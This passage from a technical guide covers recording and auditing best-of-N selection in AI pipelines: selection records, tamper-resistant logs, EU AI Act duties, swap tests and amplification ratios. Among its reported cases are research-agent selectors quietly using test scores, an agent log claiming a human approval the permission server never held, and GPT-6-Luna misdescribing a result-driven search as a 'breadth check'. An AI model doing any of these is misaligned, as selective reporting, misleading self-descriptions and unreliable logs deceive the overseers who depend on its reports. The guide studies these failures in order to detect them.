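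#### Keep the criterion with the dataset

The selection record, including the exact criterion, should stay with the data because later users can't reliably infer the criterion from the examples. For instance, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) states that its developers removed reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to focus on well-developed reasoning. Anyone who reused the remaining examples without knowing this might conclude that good reasoning is always long, and a model trained on them might learn the same pattern.

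#### Hold back a fresh evaluation set

The team should set aside some questions before the first round and never use them to choose examples, instructions or versions of the model. In the loops with 16 questions, Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 fresh questions. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. It removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a true gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

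Once the team uses the fresh questions to decide which version to keep, those questions become part of the selection set, and the team needs new ones. This includes using them to pick the best intermediate version of a model during training. The GLM-5.2 agent's best version scored 68.0% on school mathematics and its final version scored 65.4%, but part of that difference may be luck.

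## Recording the criterion, the choice and the rejects

A team needs the rejected candidates and their scores to work out how much of a winner's lead was luck, choose a cap on N, or compare training examples with the pool they came from. Many selection steps discard both. A *selection record* stores them for one selection, along with the criterion, the selector and the choice. No law or technical standard requires such a record in full. The version below is a proposal, although some of its fields are already commonly recorded.

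### The fields of a selection record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that monitoring tools collect from running software. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes for calls to AI models, so it is a fair guide to what existing tools can store.

| Field | Question it answers | In OpenTelemetry's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What did someone ask for, and how much harm could a bad result do? | The request, but not the stakes |
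| Generator and settings | Which model, instructions and limits produced the candidates? | Mostly |
| Every candidate started | How many were there, and what happened to those that crashed or stopped early? | The number requested and the outputs returned |
| Criterion and version | What was the exact rule, and when did someone fix it? | Only the name of a metric |
| Scores | How did each candidate do? | Yes, with an explanation |
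| Selector | Who or what picked? | No |
| Order shown | Which candidate did the selector see first? | No |
| Choice and reason | Which candidate won, and what reason did the selector give? | No |
| Human override | Did a person change the result, and on whose authority? | No |
| Later review | Did the chosen output turn out to be good? | Only as another score |

OpenTelemetry's attribute list covers alternatives only when they come from a single model call. Four attempts by a coding agent are four separate runs, and no attribute in the list groups them into one pool or marks the one chosen. A team can add its own attributes for both purposes. OpenTelemetry has moved the list to a separate repository, so the team may want to check there for additions first.

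For the login repair, a completed record might look like this. The times, ranks and version counts are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair a login test that fails about one time in ten; ordinary stakes |
| Generator and settings | Coding agent, version 5.1, default settings, 30-minute limit; all attempts start from the same version of the code |
| Criterion and version | All tests pass, then "Which patch best removes the cause of the failure?"; version 3, stored at 09:58 |
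| Selector | AI judge, with model name and version; one call |
| Choice and reason | Attempt 3, at 10:31; "stops two pieces of code from writing the same session record at once" |
| Human override | None; the developer accepted the judge's choice |
| Later review | Colleague approved it after 50 test runs without automatic retries, all passed; no login failures after 30 days |

| Attempt, all started at 10:00 | Versions tested | How it ended | Position shown to judge | Judge's rank |
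|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reruns the failing test | 2 | Finished | 3 | 4 |
| 2: half-second wait | 3 | Finished | 1 | 2 |
| 3: lock on the session record | 5 | Finished | 4 | 1 |
| 4: half-second wait | 2 | Finished | 2 | 3 |

If the developer stopped a fifth attempt halfway, it would still have its own row, but no rank. The software should create each row when the attempt starts, because a run that crashes can't add one afterwards. For the test loop inside each attempt, recording the number of versions is enough on an ordinary task, but the team should keep the versions themselves on a high-stakes one.

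When the selector is an AI judge, readers should treat its stated reason with caution. The judge generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may omit what actually decided the ranking.

### Fixing the criterion before generation

Scientists can often analyse the same data in many ways. In *preregistration*, they commit to a hypothesis and a method of analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot later pick whichever analysis gives the result they hoped for. Similarly, a selector who sees the candidates before settling on a criterion can pick whichever criterion favours the candidate they prefer.

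A criterion written down after the choice can fit the winner even if it played no part in the selection. Suppose a developer already likes one of four patches and could defend the choice by any of four criteria: how well the patch removes the cause, how few lines it changes, its speed, or its readability. If the rankings are independent, the favourite comes first on at least one criterion with probability 1 − (3/4)^4, or 68%. With ten criteria, the figure is 94%. Real criteria overlap, which lowers these figures.

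The team can record the criterion without revealing it by storing a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, before the first candidate starts. Tests can then stay hidden from the generator until selection is over. When a vendor keeps the judge's prompt on its own servers, as Cursor does, the user can record only the date, the product version and the model, and ask the vendor for a hash of the prompt.

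Sometimes the criterion turns out to be wrong. Just before a release, for instance, the half-second wait may be safer than a new lock. The developer should be free to override the judge, provided the record keeps the original criterion, the candidate that won under it, and the reason for the change. Scientists report departures from a registered plan in the same way. If a person asks for several designs to find out what they want, there is no criterion to fix, and the entry should be "none fixed".

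Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires something similar of any claim a company makes about its agents. A claim is auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. "We use the best of four patches" fails this test. An auditor could check the narrower claim that in March, for every repair task, the judge ranked all finished attempts by version 3 of the instruction, and the top-ranked patch went to review unless the record shows an override.

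### A record the selector cannot edit

The selector should send its scores and its choice to a separate *recorder*, a program that adds entries to a log and never changes old ones. An AI judge that can write to the log's folder might overwrite the log while cleaning up files, and a person might later reword an awkward reason to make it sound better.

Zhao constructs an example of what can go wrong when an agent keeps the only log. A firm says that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds no approval covering that email. Anyone who read only the agent's log would have believed the firm. For a selection step, the usage log of the company that runs the generating model can provide an independent check on the selection record. If the usage log shows five runs and the selection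 record shows four, a candidate is missing from the record.

Keeping logs out of an agent's reach is established advice. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems. Advice to log rejects is harder to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closest, recommending that developers log an agent's "rejected plans" along with its other reasoning. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which a controlling agent records each proposal it declines and the rule it would have broken, but the agent that makes these decisions is also the only one that writes the log.

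A *hash chain* is a common protection against later changes to a record. Each entry contains a hash that also covers the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Losing the newest entries does not, because the shorter chain is still valid. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured this weakness in a system that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead and saves each decision before it answers. In 70 runs covering 155,946 requests, with deliberate faults such as crashes and lost connections, every answer that reached a client was in the record. In a comparison test, Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still passed verification.

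A selection recorder can work in the same way, by saving the choice before it releases the winner. If saving fails on a high-stakes task, the system should hold the winner back. On other tasks, it can continue and leave a marker for the missing record. Someone outside the team should also receive the number and hash of the latest entry each day, which would reveal whether the chain was later shortened.

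A recorded choice does not prove that anyone used the output. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision but never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's deadline. The recorder therefore needs to make a second entry when the chosen output reaches its destination.

### What two existing tools keep

Bernstein, a tool that coordinates coding agents, deletes rejected attempts by default. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* explains that the tool gives each attempt a separate workspace and scores the result on tests, code style, size of change and running time. An AI judge then ranks the attempts, and Bernstein merges the winner and deletes the other workspaces. The listed metrics are a distribution of the judge's scores and counts of winners, losers and errors. An overseer can learn from these metrics that, for example, 30 attempts ended in errors last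 week, but cannot read those attempts. The user can also replace the judge's rubric for a single run, so each run's record needs its own copy of the criterion.

Plurals, a Python library for running AI agents and debates between them, stores all generated responses in the agent's history for inspection, according to its *Best-of-N Response Selection*. That history is held in the running program, so a team that wants a lasting record has to save it elsewhere.

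The Plurals library keeps the responses but does not automatically keep their scores. Its examples recalculate the scores when they print the rejects. This works for a fixed formula, but an AI judge may give a different grade the second time. With the library's sample judge, a response gets a zero if the program cannot read the judge's reply as a number, so a failed grading looks like the worst possible grade. Ties go to whichever response came first. A record of the judge's raw replies and the order of the candidates would show which gradings failed and which ties were settled by order.

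Bernstein's default saves disk space, since each extra attempt needs another workspace. A team can still save that space if it copies the patch and the transcript (the log of what the agent did) before Bernstein deletes the workspace.

### What to keep, and how much space it takes

Under the proposal, the team keeps the full record for high-stakes choices, including the text of every candidate. For other choices, it keeps the fields and scores for every candidate, the text of every winner, and the text of the rejects from one task in 20, drawn at random.

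Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a month with four attempts each, and 200 of the tasks are high-stakes. Each attempt has a 300 MB workspace, 2 MB of text (the transcript and the patch) and 2 KB of scores and other fields. The company keeps everything for six months and pays 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage.

| What the company keeps | Added each month | Stored after six months | Monthly bill by then |
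|---|---|---|---|
| Every workspace | 12 TB | 72 TB | $1,440 |
| The text of every attempt | 80 GB | 480 GB | $10 |
| The proposed plan | 24 GB | 145 GB | $3 |

A workspace is mostly a copy of code that the company already has. The patch and the identifier of the starting version are usually enough to rebuild it, so storing only those removes nearly all of the cost. Sampling the rejects then saves only $7 a month, so its main benefit here is privacy, because the number of rejects kept as text falls from 30,000 a month to about 2,070. For images or video, sampling would also save a significant amount of money.

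*Inverse-probability weighting*, a standard method from survey statistics, can also be used to estimate rates for the whole pool from the sample. Suppose a search of the 9,800 ordinary tasks finds that 294 winners and 15 of the 1,470 sampled rejects are patches that merely rerun a failing test.

1. Each sampled reject had a 1 in 20 chance of being kept, so it counts for 20. The 15 rejects stand for about 300 among all 29,400.
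2. The whole pool therefore contains about 594 such patches among 39,200 candidates, or 1.5%.
3. Among the winners the rate is 3%, twice as high, so the selection step favours this trick.

An unweighted count of the stored files would give 309 out of 11,270, or 2.7%, and hide most of the difference. If the 15 rejects come from different tasks, the pool rate has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

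These calculations work only if the recorder makes the random draw and stores the probability with each record. If the selector decides which rejects to keep, nobody knows how many others each kept reject represents. The probability can vary between pools. For instance, a team might keep half of the pools in which a person overrode the judge and count each of those twice.

Sampling whole tasks rather than single rejects gives the team the complete pools it needs to choose a cap on N, but the sample can miss a rare flaw. If ten rejects a month have the flaw, each in a different task, the sample will miss all ten in 60% of months. An automatic search for known flaws should therefore run on every candidate before deletion, and the result should be stored with the scores.

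### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight for *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, the uses listed in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and a separate group covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system that drafts several assessments of a job applicant and keeps one would probably be covered by Annex III. The login repair would normally not belong to either group.

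These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The table draws on the European Commission's texts of *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, and on *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that article.

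| Article | Main duty | Rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events, including those relevant to identifying risks | Not mentioned |
| 14 | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, and disregard or reverse its output | Not mentioned |
| 19 | Providers keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | Only if the logs contain them |
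| 26 | Organisations using the system assign competent overseers, monitor it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Only if the logs contain them |

A lawyer could still argue that Article 12 covers some rejects. If most drafts of a medical summary contain a dangerous dose and the selector usually removes them, the rejects are the best evidence of a risk. But Article 12 requires logs of events, and an entry recording that a selection took place might be enough. The Act's most detailed list of logging requirements also weakens the argument. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, it requires logs of the input data that led to a match, but not the data from searches that found nothing.

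The more natural reading is that the Act does not require anyone to keep rejects, but that a company whose system logs them automatically must probably keep those logs for six months too. Article 14 may affect selection more. An overseer who does not know that an output is the best of 20 can hardly understand the system's limits, so there is a reasonable case for telling them about the selection step.

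The technical standards are unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that, as of June 2026, an international logging standard had reached its final draft and a European one was out for comment. Once a European standard is officially adopted, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technical association VDE, says that the international draft requires logs to include failed operations, retries and fallbacks. This would cover some silent retries, but not a candidate that finished normally and was not selected. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, says that logs record events according to criteria defined in advance, so a provider could include selection in its criteria. When a harm is irreversible, the draft would also extend log storage until someone can identify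 the harm and its source.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. The evidence should include a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next. The override field can hold the first three items for each selection.

### Cost, privacy, legal exposure and unread logs

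Logging can slow a system down as well as take up space, as the introduction to the international draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, notes. In Shaw's system, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On one laptop, a single customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second. The company with 10,000 tasks a month makes one selection about every four minutes, so it would not notice the delay. A chat service that picks among candidates for every reply might notice it, and would need to spread its records over many chains.

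Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. A reject can contain the same customer data as the winner, and it may have been rightly rejected for a false statement about a real person. Keeping only a sample limits how many of these texts are stored. The team should also remove names and passwords from both winners and rejects before storage, so that the two stay comparable, and it should restrict who can read the stored texts. If the hash chain holds only hashes and the texts are stored separately, the team can delete a text at a customer's request without breaking the chain. The team should record the deletion, because a missing text affects the estimates.

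Company lawyers may object to storing rejects because they could help an opponent in court. A record might indeed show that someone chose a quicker patch over a safer one the system had produced. But the same record can show that the team applied a sensible criterion with care, which is hard to prove without it. Deleting records on a schedule that the company sets in advance and always follows is also easier to defend than deleting them after an accident, which courts in many countries can punish. The lawyers should approve the schedule before logging starts and have a way to suspend it when a dispute begins.

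The logs might go unread. Software can check part of them and raise an alert when the record and the usage log show different numbers of attempts, when the criterion is newer than the first candidate, or when the later review is still blank after 30 days. A named person can then read 20 complete pools a month, which takes five hours at 15 minutes each. According to the introduction to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. After three months, the team should drop any field that nobody has used and add any that it needed but didn't have.

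## Auditing whether the selection step does what it claims

A selection record contains the criterion that a selector was supposed to apply. An audit tests whether the selector applied it and whether its choices are better than the other candidates. The most direct published test of this kind concerns AI systems that do scientific research.

### The swap test

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. Each system runs several experiments, and an internal selector picks the one to develop further or report.

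Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three sets. They fit a model on the *training set*, compare versions of it on the *validation set*, and measure the final version once on the *test set*. If the selector also uses test scores, the winner's curse inflates the reported score.

Luo and colleagues tested whether this happens by swapping test scores among candidates. They used an invented puzzle, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not have learned the answers in training.

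1. Each system carried out research projects and logged every experiment. From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.
2. They made a copy of each set of five and reversed the test scores in it. The candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and so on.
3. The system's selector picked a winner from each version ten times per project. This gave 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the swapped ones.

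A selector that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both conditions, apart from chance.

| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
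| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both selectors used the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst-trained candidate with the original scores, but chose it in almost half of the trials after the swap. The evidence is a little weaker than 200 independent trials would provide, because the ten repeats on each project are not independent. If the repeats always agreed, there would effectively be only 20 trials per condition. The change in The AI Scientist v2 would still be clear, but the change in Agent Laboratory would be borderline.

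The experiment does not show how much the practice inflated any published result. With 10,000 test examples, as in this study, picking the best of five equally good candidates overstates accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. With 100 examples, the overstatement could be about 6 points, and further rounds of refinement against the same test set would add to it. A selector might also have a good reason to reject a candidate with high training scores and a low test score, since that pattern suggests the model has memorised its training data. In either case, the remedy is to hide the test scores until the choice is final.

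### What an auditor can find in the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an auditor could detect such selective reporting. They assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and gave them to an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only the finished paper, its accuracy was 53.5%, barely better than chance. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 70%. It caught 67% of the faulty projects, up from 32%, and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones, up from 25%.

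These figures come from a sample in which half the projects were faulty. If only one project in ten were faulty, about 22% of the flags would be correct even when the auditor had the logs, so a person would have to check each flag. The auditor might also do better with a corrected prompt, because the published prompt for selective reporting ends by asking whether the paper involves "data leakage", which is a different fault.

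The study covered two systems running on models that are now old, and one AI model did all the auditing. The researchers also planted some of the faults, mainly kinds that rarely occurred naturally. Evidence on newer agents is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which reviewers found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes two case studies from that year as pointing to selective reporting, and one of these may be the same research that the first paper reports.

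Auditors can find more when a system keeps better records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a test in which AI auditors checked 50 research claims from each of three research agents. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with the other two agents' logs.

The rest of an audit can follow four steps, starting with the cheapest.

### Step 1: replay recorded choices

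The auditor picks perhaps 50 selection records at random. For each one, the auditor reruns the stored version of the selector on the stored candidates, in their original order, and compares the result with the recorded choice. If the rerun isn't possible, the record is missing something, such as the exact prompt or a candidate that crashed.

An AI judge may choose differently on a second run, so auditors need to repeat each replay several times. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing AI judges, repeats every original judgment before changing anything and takes the most common verdict as the baseline. If the recorded winner comes first in nearly all repeats for 40 pools but rarely for the other ten, those ten are worth investigating. Their top candidates may be nearly tied, or someone may have overridden the judge without recording it.

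A selector that draws at random needs to log extra information so that an auditor can repeat the exact draw. In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), which studies how research agents choose evidence, the log stores every candidate's probability of selection in each round, the system's state just before the choice, and the random numbers.

### Step 2: change one feature

The swap test is an example of a general method, changing one feature of a candidate to see whether the choice changes. The auditor should test both features that should affect the choice and features that should not. For the login repair, the auditor could remove the lock from the winning patch but leave its description unchanged. The judge should then stop ranking that patch first. Changing the name of the model that wrote the patch should not affect the ranking.

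*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran the first kind of test by reversing the content of a response so that the correct verdict reversed too. The AI judge changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, although ambiguous rubrics or badly constructed reversals may explain some of the failures.

The repeats from step 1 serve as the baseline. Suppose the same patch wins 90% of repeats on the unchanged pool, but 70% after the auditor pads a rival with comments that add nothing. The patch now loses 30% of the time, with ordinary variation accounting for 10 percentage points and the padding for the other 20.

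The edit also has to be consistent throughout the candidate. If the auditor changes a test score in a summary but leaves the old score in the log, the contradiction may affect the selector's choice. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports a similar problem with agents that were given part of a dataset and a description of the whole. The agents spent part of their analysis trying to resolve the mismatch.

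#### When one agent generates and selects

Some agents try several analyses within a single run and report only one, so there is no separate pool of candidates to edit. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a test for this case that applies to analyses ending in a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, along with its code.
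2. The auditor draws many random subsamples of the data and runs that code on each. In some subsamples the p-value is at least as favourable as the original one, and in the rest it is less favourable.
3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, each analyse one subsample. The auditor counts how often they pick the same analysis.
4. The *selection multiplier* is the rate of picking it in favourable subsamples divided by the overall rate. Multiplying the original p-value by this number corrects for the selection.

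In one application, the researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. Copies of the agent picked its original analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The multiplier of 2.42 raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. In its log, the agent had described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", so an auditor who relied on that explanation would have missed the effect.

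The same model, working on simulated data with no real effects, reported a statistically significant finding for 97 of 99 datasets. After correction, only 5% were still significant, the rate expected by chance. But the correction took 640 replays per dataset, and it gave no estimate for 19 of the 99 because none of their replays picked the original analysis. The method also assumes that agents describe their analyses truthfully. In a simulation with a modest real effect, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance.

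#### Effects on later decisions

An auditor can also measure how much a selector influences the next decision-maker. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) varied which items a selector passed to an AI agent, drawing them from a matched pool of ordinary, relevant material. The choice of items affected the agent's decisions, but the study found no effect from their order alone.

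### Step 3: have an independent selector choose blind

In *blind reselection*, an independent selector receives the same pool and the same written criterion, without scores, model names or any sign of which candidate was originally chosen. For the login repair, an engineer from another team could read the four patches in random order and pick one.

With four candidates, two selectors picking at random agree 25% of the time. If the blind selector agrees with the recorded choice in 55 of 100 pools, that is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the original selector is bad, because the candidates may be almost equally good or the criterion may be vague.

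A third person can compare the two choices in the 45 pools where they differ, without knowing who picked which. If this person prefers the recorded choice in about half of the pools, the disagreements do little harm. If they prefer it in only ten, the original selector is probably using something other than the written criterion, or applying that criterion poorly. Adding a second blind selector helps to identify a vague criterion, because if the criterion is vague, the two blind selectors will often disagree with each other also.

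A second AI judge can check a selection by choosing again from the same pool, which saves people the time of reading every candidate. It should first be tested successfully on pools where experts already know the best candidate. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that AI judges were less reliable at picking one verified answer over four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring a single pair. The drop was largest when they had to compare long records of agents' work.

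An audit will leave some disagreements unresolved, and these should not count as passes. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026), which audits how automated researchers choose their next experiment, labels each choice *supported*, *contradicted* or *unresolved*. Guo included a program that deliberately made poor choices, and the simplest version of the audit labeled all of them unresolved. A more sensitive version, with more data, labeled 121 of 960 contradicted. These tests used simple scripted programs instead of language models, but the same caution applies to any audit with little data.

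### Step 4: compare flaw rates in winners and in the pool

The *amplification ratio* is the rate of a flaw among chosen outputs divided by its rate among all candidates. To estimate it, the auditor draws one random sample from the chosen outputs and another from all candidates, including the chosen outputs and the failed runs. Both samples should cover the same mix of tasks. Graders then check the shuffled outputs for the flaw without knowing which sample each came from.

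Suppose 2% of candidates and 6% of winners have the flaw, so the ratio is 3. If p and q are the two rates, the number of outputs needed from each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1−p) + q(1−q)] / (p−q)².

The constant 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). The formula gives 7.85 × 0.076 / 0.0016 = 373, or about 375 outputs from each group.

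| Rate in the pool | Rate among winners | Ratio | Outputs needed from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 60 |
| 2% | 6% | 3 | 375 |
| 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 7,800 |

A sample of 375 is enough to detect the difference but not to measure it precisely. With a typical result of 22 flawed winners and 7 or 8 flawed candidates, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.

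The ratio also has to be read alongside N, since it can never exceed N. Suppose 2% of candidates and 6% of winners have a flaw, a ratio of 3. In pools of four, the flaw appears in 7.8% of pools, so the selector picks a flawed candidate in about three quarters of the pools that contain one, which is a strong preference. In pools of 64, the flaw appears in 73% of pools, so the selector picks a flawed candidate in only 8% of the pools that contain one.

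#### A ratio near 1

A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if nobody expected the selector to remove the flaw. If the team claims that its judge filters out patches that hide faults, the ratio for such patches should be well below 1. The ratio can also come out near 1 in several ways when something is wrong.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The sample is too small | Calculate the range of plausible ratios |
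| The selector is picking almost at random | See whether winners are better than random candidates in any respect |
| Some tasks produce the flaw in every candidate | Recalculate using only pools in which candidates differ |
| The selector favours the flaw on some tasks and avoids it on others | Calculate the ratio for each type of task |
| Graders make mistakes | Have a second person grade part of the sample |

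If an auditor finds eight flawed outputs in each sample of 375, the estimated ratio is 1, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 2.6. When flaws are rare, grading mistakes distort the estimate more than one might expect. If graders catch 80% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones, a true ratio of 3 in the worked example appears as 1.9.

When a judge gives many candidates the same score, the selector often picks among them at random. In an example by Landesberg, a perfect selector would choose an answer of quality 0.90 from a pool of four, but a judge that gives all four the top score gets 0.74 on average. Such a judge would be useless and would have a ratio near 1 for every flaw.

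#### Rare, severe flaws

Random samples are poorly suited to finding a flaw that is rare and dangerous. If one output in 1,000 deletes customer data, a random sample of 375 outputs has a 69% chance of containing no example. The auditor therefore needs *targeted samples*, drawn from where the flaw is likely to appear, such as candidates that an automatic search has flagged, outputs from high-stakes tasks and, for a reward model, the highest-scoring candidates.

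A more efficient method is for the auditor to replace one ordinary candidate with a realistic flawed one in each of 60 real pools of four, and block the results from release. Suppose the selector picks the planted candidate in 45 of the 60 pools. If one in 1,000 candidates naturally has the flaw, a flawed candidate appears in 0.4% of pools, and the selector would pick it in three quarters of those. About 0.3% of winners would then have the flaw, three times the natural rate. Detecting this by random sampling would have taken 7,800 outputs from each group.

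If the selector never picks the planted candidate in 60 pools, the auditor can be 95% confident that it picks such candidates less than about 5% of the time. This holds only for flaws like the planted ones. Targeted and planted samples can't be used to estimate how common the flaw is, so the auditor must exclude them when calculating the overall flaw rate.

### Who should do the audit

The team that runs the selector can do the replays and most of the feature changes itself. Someone outside the team should do the blind reselection and the grading, because people who built a selector know what it tends to pick. The outsider should also draw the samples, since a team that chooses which pools to hand over can avoid the bad ones, even without meaning to.

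New York City has tried to require such independence by law for software that selects job applicants. Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) adds rules to implement the law. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the auditor must not work for an employer that seeks to use the tool, have a material financial interest in it, or have helped to use, develop or distribute it. This definition of independence is sensible for other selection steps too.

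The audits report an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The amplification ratio is a group's share of those selected divided by its share of the applicants. In this example, women are 44% of those selected and 50% of the applicants, so their amplification ratio is 0.89.

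Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits and found that independence was not enough.

- *No pass mark.* The law does not say what ratio is acceptable. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed one.
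- *Missing data.* In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If all of the missing applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, a common warning level in US employment practice. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.
- *Unrealistic data.* Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool.
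- *Overwritten results.* Some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called it "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the state found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found few. Their firm sells the bias audits that the law requires, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

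An organisation that commissions an audit can avoid most of these problems by agreeing in writing beforehand on the data, the measures and the pass mark, and by keeping every result. An auditor who tries several samples or measures and publishes only the most favourable result adds another selection step.

### Results that should stop the step

Before the audit, the team should decide which results would make it change or switch off the selector. It also needs a fallback, such as a person's choice, the previous version of the judge, or a random pick among the candidates that pass the tests. The following rules are suggestions.

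| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| More than one record in 20 lacks a candidate or the criterion | Withdraw claims about the selector until the recorder works |
| The choice follows a feature that the criterion excludes | Hide the feature from the selector and repeat the test |
| Winners are no better than random candidates | Switch the selector off and save the money |
| The selector favours a severe flaw | Switch to the fallback immediately |
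| The ratio for an ordinary flaw is clearly above 1 | Weigh the extra flaws against the benefits of selection |

The last rule requires judgment. If a team generates 10,000 outputs a month and the flaw rate rises from 2% to 6%, 400 more outputs will be flawed. If selection also produces 2,000 more working patches, the team might reasonably keep the selector and add a check for the flaw. For a severe flaw, it is better to act on a few confirmed cases than to wait for a full sample, because a false alarm does little harm if the fallback is good.

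For ordinary flaws, the auditor should fix the sample size in advance. Testing for significance at five equally spaced points and stopping at the first positive result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Gunsilius and colleagues likewise warn against adding replays until the result crosses a threshold. Some statistical methods allow repeated checks, but they need larger samples.

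### When the team tunes the selector to the audit

Goodhart's law also applies to audit measures once the team adjusts the selector to improve them. Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 3 for patches that rerun a failing test until it passes. The team tells the judge to reject such patches, and the ratio falls to 0.5. This is a real improvement, but the judge may still favour patches that hide the same fault in another way, such as by catching and discarding the error message. The original measure can no longer reveal that weakness.

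*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) sets up a small version of this situation. A language model is given a list of possible reports about its own decision and must choose the one with the highest expected reward under an announced audit rule. A developer who tries several versions of a judge's prompt and keeps the one with the best audit result makes much the same choice.

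To keep the team from tuning the selector to the audit, the auditor usually withholds some of the test material. For example, the auditor can randomly divide the list of flaws, feature changes and planted candidates into two halves and show the team only one. If the selector's results improve on the visible half after tuning but stay the same on the hidden half, the team has adapted the selector to the audit. Once the team has seen the hidden half in detail, the auditor needs new material, as with evaluation questions. The hidden half stays useful for longer if the auditor tells the team only whether the selector passed on it, but this also makes faults harder to fix. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the details of any severe flaw and replace those items.

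## Telling readers and users how an output was selected

People who rely on a selected output rarely see its selection record or audit results, so they depend on what the publisher tells them. A correct proof shows that an AI system can produce such a proof, but to judge how often it does so, readers also need to know how many attempts there were and how someone chose among them. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, could not reliably establish these details in its first round and redesigned the next round to do so.

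### The first batch of First Proof

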